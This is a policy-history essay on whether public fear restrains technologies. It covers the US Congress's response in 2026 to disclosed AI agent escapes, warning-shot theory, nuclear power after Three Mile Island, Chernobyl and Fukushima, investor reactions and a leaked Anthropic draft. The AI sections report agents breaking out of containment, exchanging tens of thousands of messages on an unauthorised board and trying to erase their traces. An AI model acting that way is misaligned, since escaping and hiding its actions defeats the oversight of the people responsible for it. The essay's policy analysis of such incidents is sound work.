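Even in September, the public's alarm covered much more than escaping agents. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by Ortutay and Sanders, was most worried about self-driving trucks taking his job. Data centres were an issue in several major election campaigns. A legislator could respond to these concerns with a retraining programme or a limit on data centres, but a retraining programme would not slow frontier development.

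### Seven weeks, then one week

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident on 21 July, but Congress reacted most strongly in the second week of September. eNCA's *Alarm over AI grows as divided US Congress struggles to act* (2026), an AFP report, dated the alarm to Coxon's resignation on 8 September and Amodei's essay that Saturday. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, linked several new bipartisan efforts to the employees who had publicly voiced their fears. Congress had been away for much of the interval, which explains part of the delay. Still, the pattern fits Birkland's theory, because an incident with no visible victims became a political event once insiders had told the public how to interpret it.

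Some of the proposals already existed. Senators Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) had introduced a bill in 2025 to set up a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. On 15 September Solender reported that they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote, citing "rogue AI agent swarms" in their letter. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) had a House bill requiring AI systems to have a switch that lets humans shut them down. Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) had been working on a national framework since before the summer. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described their draft on 4 June, when a safety group was already complaining that it did too little.

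Other senators were still drafting a bipartisan bill. On 10 September, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that it might appear within a week. According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), the negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that they also wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but the draft would have overridden state AI laws. On 15 September, AFP noted that the senators had still not published a text.

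John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act came closer to a decision than any other bill. Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted every advanced model sold in the United States to have a "kill switch" controlled by the company rather than the government. On 16 September he asked the Senate for unanimous consent, which avoids a lengthy debate but lets a single senator stop the bill. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. Anadolu Agency's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul thought the mandate was so open-ended that it could reach search engines and medical software, and that Congress should first understand the technology better. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence, but Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay.

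CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026) reported that some House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards. Johnson declined to take up AI legislation before the House left for six weeks of campaigning. He had told CNN that if Congress rushed to regulate in an emergency session, "we will lose the race to China". President Trump called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax. Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*, described the window for action before the midterm elections as "essentially shut".

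Opposition from Republican leaders was the most important obstacle, but there were others. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate. AFP pointed out that AI falls under many committees that rarely move together, and that Democrats disagreed, with Bernie Sanders wanting to ban superintelligent AI and others wanting tougher reviews. According to ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026), Rick Scott, a Florida Republican, listed the budget among the things Congress had failed to finish and asked, "So you think we're going to get AI done?"

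### From Anthropic's draft to three stronger bills

On 16 October, while Congress was campaigning, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had circulated. The Next Web reported that safety advocates found it weaker than the main bill before Congress, because outside evaluators would not need a licence and the government could block a model only by convincing a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

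Democrats won both chambers in November. AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign, according to Smith's (2026) *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, so the result was hardly a referendum on it. But the election ended Republican leaders' control of the agenda from January, and within a month members had produced tougher proposals. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compared three of them in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

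| Bill | Who evaluates the models | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government staff working inside the companies | Binding safety standards, liability for models' unintended actions, and limits on pace |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need a licence before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

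The SAFE draft is the most relevant to restraint. It would let CAISI, the government's AI testing centre, limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or how many resources go into building them. CAISI could also require a set level of human oversight, which would let it ban fully automated AI research. Hashim and colleagues called the draft the first bill to tackle pacing directly. The disclosures probably contributed to the pacing clause, because the employees' statement made pacing a political demand in July, a week after OpenAI announced the break-in.

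The treatment of state laws also changed. The June draft would have suspended them for three years, and the September Senate draft would also have overridden them. On 16 September a coalition of advocacy groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter published by ARI (2026) and urged senators not to trade strong state laws for weaker federal standards. None of the three December bills overrides stronger state laws. The election is an alternative explanation, since Democrats had less reason to compromise after winning. The revised FRONTIER Act no longer has Obernolte as a formal sponsor, and SAFE is the only one of the three bills with a Republican backer.

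By early December Congress had passed none of these bills. The White House had by then moved towards approving models before release, so MONITOR would largely write the administration's practice into law. SAFE would allow emergency orders to halt development almost at once, but most of its other measures would take effect only after 18 months.

### State laws and the European Union

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, were both law before the summer. The disclosures came too late to cause either one, but they gave the sponsors an argument for keeping the laws when Congress was considering overriding them.

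The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. On 2 August 2026, 12 days after OpenAI's disclosure, the European Commission gained the power under the Act to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month.

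Both companies had disclosed their agents' escapes themselves. If the Commission goes ahead, it will show that disclosure can lead to enforcement without new legislation. It may also lead other developers to disclose less. The case could fail, because some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers this kind of testing. Companies also do not have to slow down during an investigation.

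### Do warning shots work?

Many people who fear an AI takeover expect governments to act only after a warning shot, a limited AI incident that could alert people to a larger danger while there is still time to respond. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator and former technology executive, made the general point to the Associated Press, saying, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment."

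The Option Space examined whether past crises, including Chernobyl, the ozone hole and COVID-19, led to international agreements. Agreements seemed more likely under five conditions: an established institution could bring governments together, the cause was unambiguous, the harm crossed borders, governments' incentives lined up, and a remedy was ready. The ozone hole met most of them. Chemists had proposed in 1974 that industrial gases were destroying the ozone layer, and industry held off regulation for about ten years. By the time scientists announced the hole in 1985, the UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiation and the chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes. Because of this earlier work, governments were able to act quickly, signing the Montreal Protocol in 1987.

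The Hugging Face incident met fewer of these conditions. Its cause was clear because OpenAI admitted it, and several remedies had been proposed. But it did little visible harm across borders, and the American government saw AI as a contest with China. A national law may not require all of these conditions, since it needs no foreign consent. But a warning shot must still turn people against rapid development, and AI hacking can instead persuade a government that it needs better AI to defend itself. People can also get used to small incidents after a long run of them.

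A deeper problem with waiting for a warning shot is that, by definition, nothing terrible has happened yet, so people will see the event as a warning only if they already find the larger danger plausible. Others can see an embarrassing bug that engineers found and fixed, or even evidence that the safeguards work. Reactions in the summer of 2026 gave this objection plenty of support. Brad Carson, the president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, wrote that "the warning is already here", and the sponsors of the state laws used the phrase "warning shot". Trump saw a hoax after the same incidents. Hawley cited them in support of a bill he had introduced the year before.

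One reply is that advocates can prepare people by explaining what a dangerous incident would look like before it happens. Detailed evidence also leaves less room for reassuring interpretations. According to *The people building the most powerful AI are telling us to slow* (Carson, 2026), later reports by OpenAI and by the evaluators METR and Redwood Research described hundreds of agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and trying to erase the traces. Such behaviour is difficult to dismiss as a bug. Some politicians did seem to respond. Anna Paulina Luna, a Florida Republican, called for a special session on AI when the leader of her own party in the House was warning against one.

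Another objection accepts that a warning shot may frighten people but doubts that the fear will do any good. Frightened legislators may know that something is wrong but not what would fix it, and so choose whatever is easiest to explain. Hurried rules may also fall hardest on the countries and companies that were already careful, and so help the reckless ones catch up. Kennedy's bill illustrates the first danger, since a kill switch is easy to understand but useful only if someone knows when to press it. By Carson's account, the escapes built up from May to July while the agents tried to hide what they had done, and OpenAI discovered the break-in only on 20 July.

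Better remedies were available, however. Carson proposed mandatory reporting of incidents during internal testing, guaranteed access for independent auditors, and binding standards for high-risk internal evaluations. He pointed out that airlines and banks already have to report their incidents. The December bills are more precise than anything senators could have passed in the panic of mid-September, so Paul had a point about haste. But while senators waited, the companies kept releasing stronger models.

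### Did attention fade, and did preparation help?

Downs was right about the order of events but, so far, not about the decline in public interest. His third stage, second thoughts, began within days, when Johnson and Trump told voters that regulation would hand the lead to China. AI then played a fairly small part in the election campaign, which looks like his fourth stage. But Congress returned to the subject in December with stronger bills. Hashim and colleagues also reported a new poll in which voters wanted the next president to support an AI slowdown.

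This isn't a clean test, because new incidents kept occurring, including OpenAI's second escape in September and the further cases Anthropic disclosed in October, so the public was never reacting to a single event. Less than five months had passed since the Hugging Face disclosure, whereas environmental issues of the kind Downs had in mind stayed prominent for years. A poll repeating AP-NORC's question next spring would be more informative if no new incidents occur over the winter.

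Having a finished bill ready in September got its sponsors attention but no law. Hawley and Blumenthal had a text about a year old, while the senators working on a duty of care had published nothing, and neither group got its bill passed. Kingdon's theory explains this, since the problem and several solutions were present but political conditions were unfavorable. Preparation mattered more where legislators had already passed a law. The Commission could question OpenAI and Anthropic that autumn because the AI Act was in force, whereas Hawley could only open a Senate investigation and write letters.

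The politics will be different when the new Congress meets in January 2027, but the sponsors will still face a possible veto from Trump. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) expects this threat to push legislators towards lighter rules. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both chambers, so a bill strong enough to slow frontier AI development would need either the president's signature or many Republican votes.

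## Nuclear power after Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima

Nuclear power looks like the strongest precedent for slowing a commercial technology through public fear, but the timing only partly fits that explanation. In the 1960s and early 1970s, utilities across the rich world built reactors quickly. Three accidents then frightened the public, and construction in much of the West nearly stopped. However, American orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, and several countries kept building after Fukushima. If the accidents caused the slowdown, alarming news can restrain an industry with powerful backers for decades.

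### The accidents and what officials said about them

At 4 a.m. on Wednesday 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open in the second reactor at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, which had been in service for only 12 weeks. Cooling water leaked out, but the operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency supply. About half the core melted, although little radiation escaped. The plant's owner at first played down the trouble. *Three Mile Island* (2004), a day-by-day history, titles its chapter on Thursday "The Danger Is Over for People Off Site" and its chapter on Friday "Going to Hell in a Handbasket". On Friday the governor advised pregnant women and small children near the plant to leave, and well over 100,000 people left.

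Explosions destroyed a reactor at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, during a safety test on 26 April 1986. It burned for days, and fallout reached much of Europe. The Soviet government waited 36 hours before telling local residents, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024). Swedish monitors detected the radiation, and Soviet news admitted the accident on 28 April. Officials then blamed the plant's operators, although Soviet engineers had known since 1983 that the control rods could briefly raise the reactor's power instead of cutting it. GZERO Media (2026) argued that the cover-up destroyed the public's faith in the government's promise of openness.

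On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and three of them melted down. The owner, TEPCO, did not confirm the meltdowns until May, and it admitted in 2016 that its president had told staff to avoid the word "meltdown". TEPCO had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami of more than 15 metres could hit the plant, but it had not built defences against one. According to the Cato Institute (2020), the evacuation caused an estimated 1,232 deaths, and radiation is projected to cause 130 eventually.

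False reassurance probably made the public reaction worse. The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey wrote in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause* that the accident made people think twice largely because the industry had assured them it couldn't happen. Anthropic ran a similar risk in August 2026, when it expressed confidence in its guardrails and then revealed within two weeks that it had paused training.

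### American orders fell before Three Mile Island

The best evidence against blaming the accidents for everything is the order book. EIA's *Annual Energy Review 2003*, from the US government's energy statistics agency, gives these figures for American reactors:

| Year | Orders | Cancellations | Year | Orders | Cancellations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 29 | 0 | 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 | 1978 | 2 | 13 |
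| 1969 | 9 | 0 | 1979 | 0 | 6 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 | 1980 | 0 | 15 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 | 1981 | 0 | 9 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 | 1982 | 0 | 18 |
| 1973 | 42 | 0 | 1983 | 0 | 6 |
| 1974 | 28 | 9 | 1984 | 0 | 6 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 | 1985 | 0 | 2 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 | 1986 | 0 | 2 |

Utilities ordered 108 reactors between 1972 and 1974, but only 13 in the next four years. By the end of 1978 they had cancelled 53, more than two-fifths of the reactors they would cancel by 2003. According to Koomey, they eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

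Weak demand was the main reason. In the late 1960s utilities expected electricity use to grow by about 7% a year, which meant doubling their capacity every ten years. The oil embargo of 1973 raised prices and slowed the economy, and growth in electricity use fell to around 3%. Utilities normally keep 15–20% more capacity than they need at the busiest hour of the year. By 1975 the national margin was 35%, and it stayed at 30% or more until at least 1984. Interest rates, which peaked at around 20% at about the time of the accident, made matters worse because a reactor is expensive to build and earns nothing until it is finished.

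EIA's *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) examined 100 cancellations, using reasons given in regulators' decisions or by the utilities. Lower demand forecasts contributed to about half. Trouble raising money contributed to 44 and was the only reason for five. Changing regulations contributed to 37 but were never the only reason. In 18 cases other sources of power had become cheaper, and state authorities refused permission for six units. Because most cancellations had several causes, the counts don't show how much each one mattered. Utilities also had an interest in blaming outside factors, so the analysts checked the reasons against industry-wide data, which supported the fall in demand and the shortage of capital.

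Demand can't fully explain the cancellations, though. Over the same period, utilities cancelled only 39 fossil-fuel plants, with about a fifth of the combined capacity of the cancelled reactors. Nuclear plants took longer to build, and their final cost was uncertain. The Cato Institute reports that construction costs rose by 190% among the 48 reactors that utilities started from 1967 onwards and finished before the accident.

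Some of that increase came from worries about safety, which were common well before 1979. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) cites a count of federal guides on acceptable reactor design and construction, which grew from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. Regulators often applied new rules to half-built plants, and builders sometimes had to tear out finished work. A fire damaged the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. Three nuclear engineers left General Electric and joined the opponents of nuclear power. In 1976 California banned new plants until the industry had dealt with its waste. The early fall in orders therefore shows that Three Mile Island did not cause the collapse, but it does not rule out fear as a cause, because fear had been making reactors slower and more expensive to build for years.

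### What Three Mile Island added

After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, stopped issuing operating licences for ten months. It also began to require an approved plan for evacuating the area before a plant could open. The NRC already had the powers to do this, so Congress did not have to pass a new law. The European Commission also had the powers it needed when it questioned OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026.

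The best-known estimate of the effect on costs comes from Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus. According to Pielke, they compared reactors finished before the accident with reactors that were under construction at the time and opened later. The later group had a median construction cost 2.8 times as high and took 2.2 times as long to build. The costs are "overnight" costs, which exclude interest. Pielke concludes that the extra money went on redesign and rework.

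That conclusion overstates the accident's effect. Costs were already climbing steeply, so plants finished in the 1980s would have cost more in any case. Some utilities also deliberately slowed construction because they no longer needed the electricity. Overnight cost also excludes interest, which makes delays expensive for a company that has borrowed at 15 or 20%. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*, criticised the study for leaving out interest and for selective use of data. The 2.8 figure is best read as describing a group of reactors that faced several problems, of which Three Mile Island was only one.

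The Shoreham plant on Long Island shows how the new rules could give opponents a veto. It was nearly finished by the mid-1980s, after 12 years and $4.2 billion. But the local county refused to take part in any evacuation plan because it said people could not get off the island in time, and the state backed the county. Shoreham received its full licence in April 1989, closed two months later and never sold power commercially.

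Most plants that were well advanced did open. The number of operable American reactors rose from 69 in 1979 to a peak of 112 in 1990, and their output more than doubled. The reactors also ran under stricter rules. *Three Mile Island and the Federal Reform of the Nuclear Power Industry* describes new inspection and safety protocols and new training standards for operators. Those changes count as restraint too, because they made the industry safer without stopping it.

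It is harder to say whether utilities would have resumed ordering without the accident. Koomey thought that slow demand, high interest rates and the industry's other troubles together mattered more to new orders than Three Mile Island. In 1989 the GAO, which audits the government for Congress, still named increased costs and strong public opposition as obstacles to a new plant. So the accident explains very little of the collapse in orders and some of the cost of finishing the plants already under construction. It may also have helped prevent new orders after the economy recovered.

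### Chernobyl and the coal lobby

Makarin and colleagues make the strongest claim for the effect of a single accident. They compared the yearly change in the number of operating reactors before and after Chernobyl in the 34 countries that had ever built a nuclear plant. On their simplest estimate, the average country added 0.3 fewer reactors a year after the accident. When they allowed for national income or for each country's trend, the drop was 0.6 to 0.7. The drop was much larger in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 (0.7 to 1.2 fewer a year) than in the others (0 to 0.3 fewer).

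Long lead times weaken this result. A reactor that opened in 1988 had typically been ordered more than ten years earlier, so a sudden drop in openings after 1986 mostly reflects decisions from the 1970s. The United States had more reactors than any other country in the sample, and its utilities had ordered none since 1978. They cancelled only six between 1986 and 1990, while the number of operable reactors rose by 11 from the end of 1986 to the end of 1990. Chernobyl could still lead countries to close existing plants or abandon half-built ones, as it did in Italy, but it could not reduce American orders, which had already stopped.

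The same study has more convincing evidence about politics. It matched donations from fossil fuel companies to more than 37,000 votes by members of Congress on nuclear bills between 1979 and 2014. Before Chernobyl, members who received more of this money were no less likely to vote for nuclear power. After Chernobyl, a given member became less likely to vote for it as the donations grew, especially in close votes. In Britain, Members of Parliament sponsored by the miners' unions began to speak against nuclear power much more often than their colleagues, though they showed no greater interest in other public safety issues.

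Donors may have rewarded members who had already changed their minds, so the American figures don't prove that money bought votes. But both countries fit Birkland's account of focusing events, in which an accident helps groups that already wanted change. Coal companies and miners had disliked nuclear power for years, and Chernobyl gave them an argument that voters would listen to. Frontier AI has no competitor as large as the coal industry that would gain from its decline.

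Makarin and colleagues also estimate that the slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life worldwide, 141 million of them in the United States, because countries burned more fossil fuel. They warn against taking the figure literally. The American figure is especially doubtful because it holds only if utilities would have resumed building reactors in the late 1980s without Chernobyl.

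### Germany and Japan shut working reactors

The case for a direct effect is strongest after Fukushima, when two governments shut down reactors that were running well and producing cheap electricity, even though the economics of those plants had not changed in March 2011.

Germany had been arguing about nuclear power since the 1970s. About a decade before Fukushima, Gerhard Schröder's government negotiated a plan to close every reactor by about 2022. In 2010, only months before the accident, Angela Merkel's government extended the reactors' lives, in some cases into the 2030s. After the accident, an estimated 250,000 people protested. Merkel almost immediately suspended the extensions and took eight older reactors offline, and by the end of May 2011 her government had returned to the 2022 deadline.

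Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of the closures using hourly data from 2010 to 2017, when ten of Germany's 17 reactors shut. They trained a model to predict each power station's output with and without the closures, and found that coal plants and imports filled most of the gap. In the working paper, they put the cost to society at about $12 billion a year, more than 70% of it from deaths caused by air pollution. In the journal version (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022), they lowered the total to between €3 billion and €8 billion but still attributed most of it to those deaths. In both versions, they concluded that the phase-out cost more than the avoided accidents were worth.

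In a 2015 survey, more than 81% of Germans supported the phase-out. Jarvis and colleagues suggest that people overestimate the danger of nuclear accidents and notice air pollution less. A meltdown happens at a known time and place, but nobody can identify the particular people who died because a coal plant ran for longer.

Japan's shutdown went further. Japan had got about 30% of its electricity from nuclear power, and by May 2012 it got none. The utilities replaced it with imported coal, gas and oil, which cost more. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021) studied the effect on households in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*. Each region had a single power company, which needed the government's permission to change its prices, so prices rose at different times and by different amounts. The increase was 38% around Tokyo, which had relied heavily on nuclear power,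 but only 15% in the Chugoku region, which had hardly used it.

Most Japanese homes use electricity for heating. Neidell and colleagues studied monthly deaths in 21 large cities from 2007 to 2014 and found that cold weather killed more people where electricity had become more expensive. They attributed at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. The cities hold 28% of Japan's population, so if people elsewhere reacted in the same way, the national total would be more than 4,500.

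Neidell and colleagues compare this toll with the 130 projected deaths from radiation. The contrast is striking but slightly misleading, because closing the other reactors could not save anyone from an accident that had already happened. The fair comparison is with deaths from accidents that the shutdown might have prevented, and nobody knows how many there would have been. A temporary closure for inspection was reasonable in a country with frequent earthquakes and a utility that had ignored its own tsunami forecast, but keeping nearly every reactor shut for years is much harder to defend.

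### Countries that stopped and countries that went on

Italy held a referendum in November 1987 and closed its last reactors in 1990. When a later government tried to bring nuclear power back, voters overwhelmingly rejected the plan in June 2011. Germany closed its last three reactors in April 2023. France, South Korea and China all kept building after Chernobyl. China suspended approvals for new plants after Fukushima but resumed them in 2012, and by 2025 its reactors produced 62% as much electricity as America's.

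Distance from the disaster doesn't explain the difference. A Kennan Institute blog noted that countries near Chernobyl seem less troubled by its memory than many farther away. Ukraine gets more than half its electricity from reactors, and The Nation's *30 Years After the Chernobyl Meltdown, Why Is the Ukrainian Government Pushing* reported that it was extending their lives instead of closing them. Exposure does affect voters, though. *The Electoral Consequences of Nuclear Fallout* (Mehic, 2020) found that Swedish municipalities with more fallout gave more votes to the anti-nuclear Green Party, which entered parliament in 1988. Yet Sweden still runs reactors, because they would have been hard to replace.

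Countries' need for nuclear power is a better explanation. Italy had only a handful of reactors, and Germany had plenty of coal. France had little coal, oil or gas of its own and had committed itself to nuclear power after the 1973 oil shock. South Korea was also short of fuel, and its demand for electricity was growing fast, as China's was later. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (2016) cites an earlier statistical study by Fuhrmann, which found that economic development made countries more likely to build reactors.

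The number of authorities that could block a reactor also mattered. *Global Divergence in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (2022) proposes that reactors take longer to build in Western countries than in East Asia partly because local and regional governments there have more power. In the United States, a utility had to satisfy the NRC, a state commission and often a county, and any of them could respond to frightened residents. In France and South Korea, a single state-owned company built most or all of the reactors, and in China a few state-owned companies did. South Korea also repeatedly built one standard design, and its construction costs fell by about half between 1972 and 1997, which made it easier to disregard accidents abroad.

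Democracy alone did not decide the outcome, since France was a democracy throughout and South Korea became one in the late 1980s. South Korea adopted a phase-out in 2017, but a new president dropped it in 2022. Japan was as short of fuel as either country and still stopped, but the accident had happened there.

### Reactors, bombs and AI models

A utility that cancelled a nuclear plant could stay in business by burning coal or gas and selling its customers the same electricity, whereas an AI company that abandons a frontier model has to sell a weaker one.

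American utilities also bore little of the cost of cancelling reactors. The 1983 EIA study found that they had spent about $10 billion on the 100 reactors they cancelled, and that regulators usually passed most of these losses on to customers and taxpayers. By contrast, OpenAI's investors would bear the loss if it cancelled a training run.

A nuclear plant is also easy to obstruct. It occupies a fixed site for a decade before it earns any money, and its owner needs permission at several stages. Data centres resemble reactors in this respect, which helps explain why local campaigns against them have had some success. But once a company has a data centre, it can start a new training run without anyone's permission, at least until Congress passes something like the bills of December 2026.

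The most important difference between nuclear power and AI is competition. An American utility lost nothing when France opened a reactor, because the two did not sell electricity to the same people. Nobody expected the country with the most nuclear power stations to dominate the others. The people who run frontier AI companies, and many politicians, do believe something like that about leading in AI.

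Nuclear weapons are the better comparison on this point, and fear of accidents slowed them much less than it slowed nuclear power. In October 1957 a reactor at Windscale in England, which made plutonium for British bombs, caught fire and spread radioactive iodine over the countryside. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan suppressed the full report, partly because he was trying to restore nuclear cooperation with the United States and feared the report would discourage the Americans. Britain permanently closed Windscale's two plutonium reactors, but it tested a hydrogen bomb in November and got its plutonium elsewhere.

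The Chernobyl accident also led the US Department of Energy to shut the N Reactor at Hanford, in Washington state, which made plutonium for weapons and used graphite, as Chernobyl's reactors did. The department never restarted it. But the United States already had more plutonium than it needed, and it kept testing bombs until 1992. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The large cuts in American and Soviet arsenals came from arms treaties and the end of the Cold War. In both countries, safety fears could lead the government to close a particular dangerous reactor, but not to fall behind its rival.

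Frontier AI has something in common with both nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Companies sell it to ordinary customers, as utilities sell electricity, and governments want it for hacking and defence. The nuclear record suggests that a frightening disclosure could restrain commercial AI by adding inspections and delays and making new projects less attractive. It gives little reason to expect the same disclosure to slow a programme that a government considers essential to its security.

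### Restarts and how long the fear lasted

By 2026 governments and companies were reviving nuclear power in several countries that had turned away from it. SAN's *40 years after Chernobyl, the US pushes nuclear power once again* reported that President Trump had signed four executive orders in May 2025 to speed up licensing and reactor testing, and that he wanted 300 gigawatts of new capacity by 2050, about three times what the United States has now. Isachenkov (2026), in *40 years after Chernobyl, Iran War pushes world toward nuclear again*, linked the renewed interest to the war on Iran. The oil shock of 1973 had similarly pushed France towards reactors. Japan allowed its first reactor to restart in August 2015, and 14 were back in service by the end of 2024. Italy's government approved a bill in 2025 to let nuclear power return.

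Technology companies are now among the industry's most eager customers, because AI data centres need a great deal of electricity at all hours. Carnegie Endowment's *Beyond the Hype* reports that some sign long contracts to buy power at a fixed price from existing or planned plants, and some invest in young companies developing smaller reactors. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of power from the undamaged first reactor at Three Mile Island. It had run for decades after the accident at the neighbouring reactor, until its owner closed it in 2019 because it could not compete with cheap gas. The owner planned to restart it in 2027. In 2025 the NRC cleared the closed Palisades plant in Michigan to restart.

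Owners have also kept old reactors running. Many American plants are licensed to operate for 60 years instead of the original 40, and in 2022 California dropped its plan to close its last nuclear plant in 2025. This was partly an unintended result of fear. Makarin and colleagues found that democracies that stopped building new reactors ran their old ones past their planned retirement dates, and that older reactors have more accidents.

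American support for nuclear energy fell after Fukushima but has since recovered, although Corey Hinderstein (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment wrote that "a nuclear accident anytime is a nuclear accident for all time". Gallup found that 62% of Americans favoured nuclear energy in 2010 and 44% in 2016, and Makarin and colleagues cite this drop as an effect of Fukushima. But support was still 57% in 2012, a year after the accident, and much of the drop came later, when energy was cheap and people saw less need for reactors. By 2025 support was back to 61%.

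Public support for nuclear power has recovered much faster than the industry. Two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, and Pielke cites a government report that attributes the overruns partly to workers' inexperience after 30 years in which the country built almost no reactors. Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power* notes that another reactor, Watts Bar 2 in Tennessee, opened in 2016, 43 years after construction began. The pause lasted long enough to destroy the industry's ability to build, so the slowdown outlasted the fear that had contributed to it. A short pause in AI training would not destroy a company's ability to resume. OpenAI still had its staff, chips and models when it restarted its largest run in August 2026, and it released GPT-6 Astra within weeks.

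People now discuss civil nuclear power as a race too. Pielke asks whether the United States is bound to fall behind China, and he wants limits on the NRC's power to change a design during construction. Lovering, whose cost estimates he relies on, supports nuclear power but worries about how the current government is promoting it. Trump fired an NRC commissioner without cause a few weeks after signing the executive orders. Lovering warns in *When Power Becomes a Liability* that treating the regulator this way could turn the public against nuclear energy again.

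## Investor fear

American utilities cancelled many reactors partly because they had trouble raising money. AI developers also depend on outside capital, so frightened investors might slow them down even where legislators can't. Investors who hear that a system is dangerous might expect the developer to lose customers or have to pay damages, and would then want a higher return before putting in more money.

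Suppose a developer plans to spend $10 billion on a training run and expects to get $12 billion back a year later, a return of 20%. If investors will accept 15%, the company can pay them and keep a profit. But if an alarming leak makes them demand 25%, the expected return is too low to pay them, and the company has to wait or train something smaller.

Investor fear can restrain a developer only if investors expect the danger to cost the company money. Most of the harm from a dangerous AI system would fall on people who own no shares in its developer, so it threatens profits only if courts, regulators or customers make the developer pay. In the case of human extinction, selling shares would not save the investor. The developer must also need investors' money. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before it sold shares to the public, though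 it had also committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing. A developer that runs short of money could rush out a product to earn revenue instead of slowing down.

### How event studies work

Economists usually measure investors' reaction to news with an event study. A share price moves every day for many reasons, so they first estimate how it would have moved without the news, based on how closely the share followed the market over an earlier period. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026), for example, used the period from 250 to 30 trading days before each event. The abnormal return is the actual return minus the return predicted from the market's movement that day.

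*Can Language Models Identify Shadow Trading Targets?* (2026) includes figures for the day the chipmaker Microchip announced that it would buy a competitor, Microsemi. Shares in Broadcom, another chipmaker, fell 1.28%, less than the 1.66% fall expected from the market's movement. Broadcom's abnormal return was therefore −1.28% − (−1.66%) = +0.38%.

The method works best when the news is a surprise and nothing else important happens at the same time. Even then, it measures how investors expect the news to affect a company's profits, which may have little to do with how dangerous the technology is.

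### The Mythos leak

Anthropic's blog ran on a content management system that made every uploaded file public unless someone marked it private. According to *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (Nolan, 2026), nearly 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who knew how to request them. Two security researchers, Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, separately found the material. Fortune told Anthropic about the exposed files on 26 March 2026, and the company closed off access and blamed "human error".

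One file was a draft blog post, already laid out as a web page with a publication date. Nolan (2026) described its contents in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*. Anthropic had finished training Claude Mythos, which it called "by far the most powerful AI model we've ever developed". The model belonged to a new tier, Capybara, which was larger and more expensive than the company's existing Opus models. Anthropic thought the model posed unprecedented cybersecurity risks and was far ahead of any other at hacking, and it expected a wave of models that would outpace defenders. It planned to give defenders access first. The draft therefore described both the model's dangers and its capabilities, and Anthropic confirmed the main points when Fortune asked.

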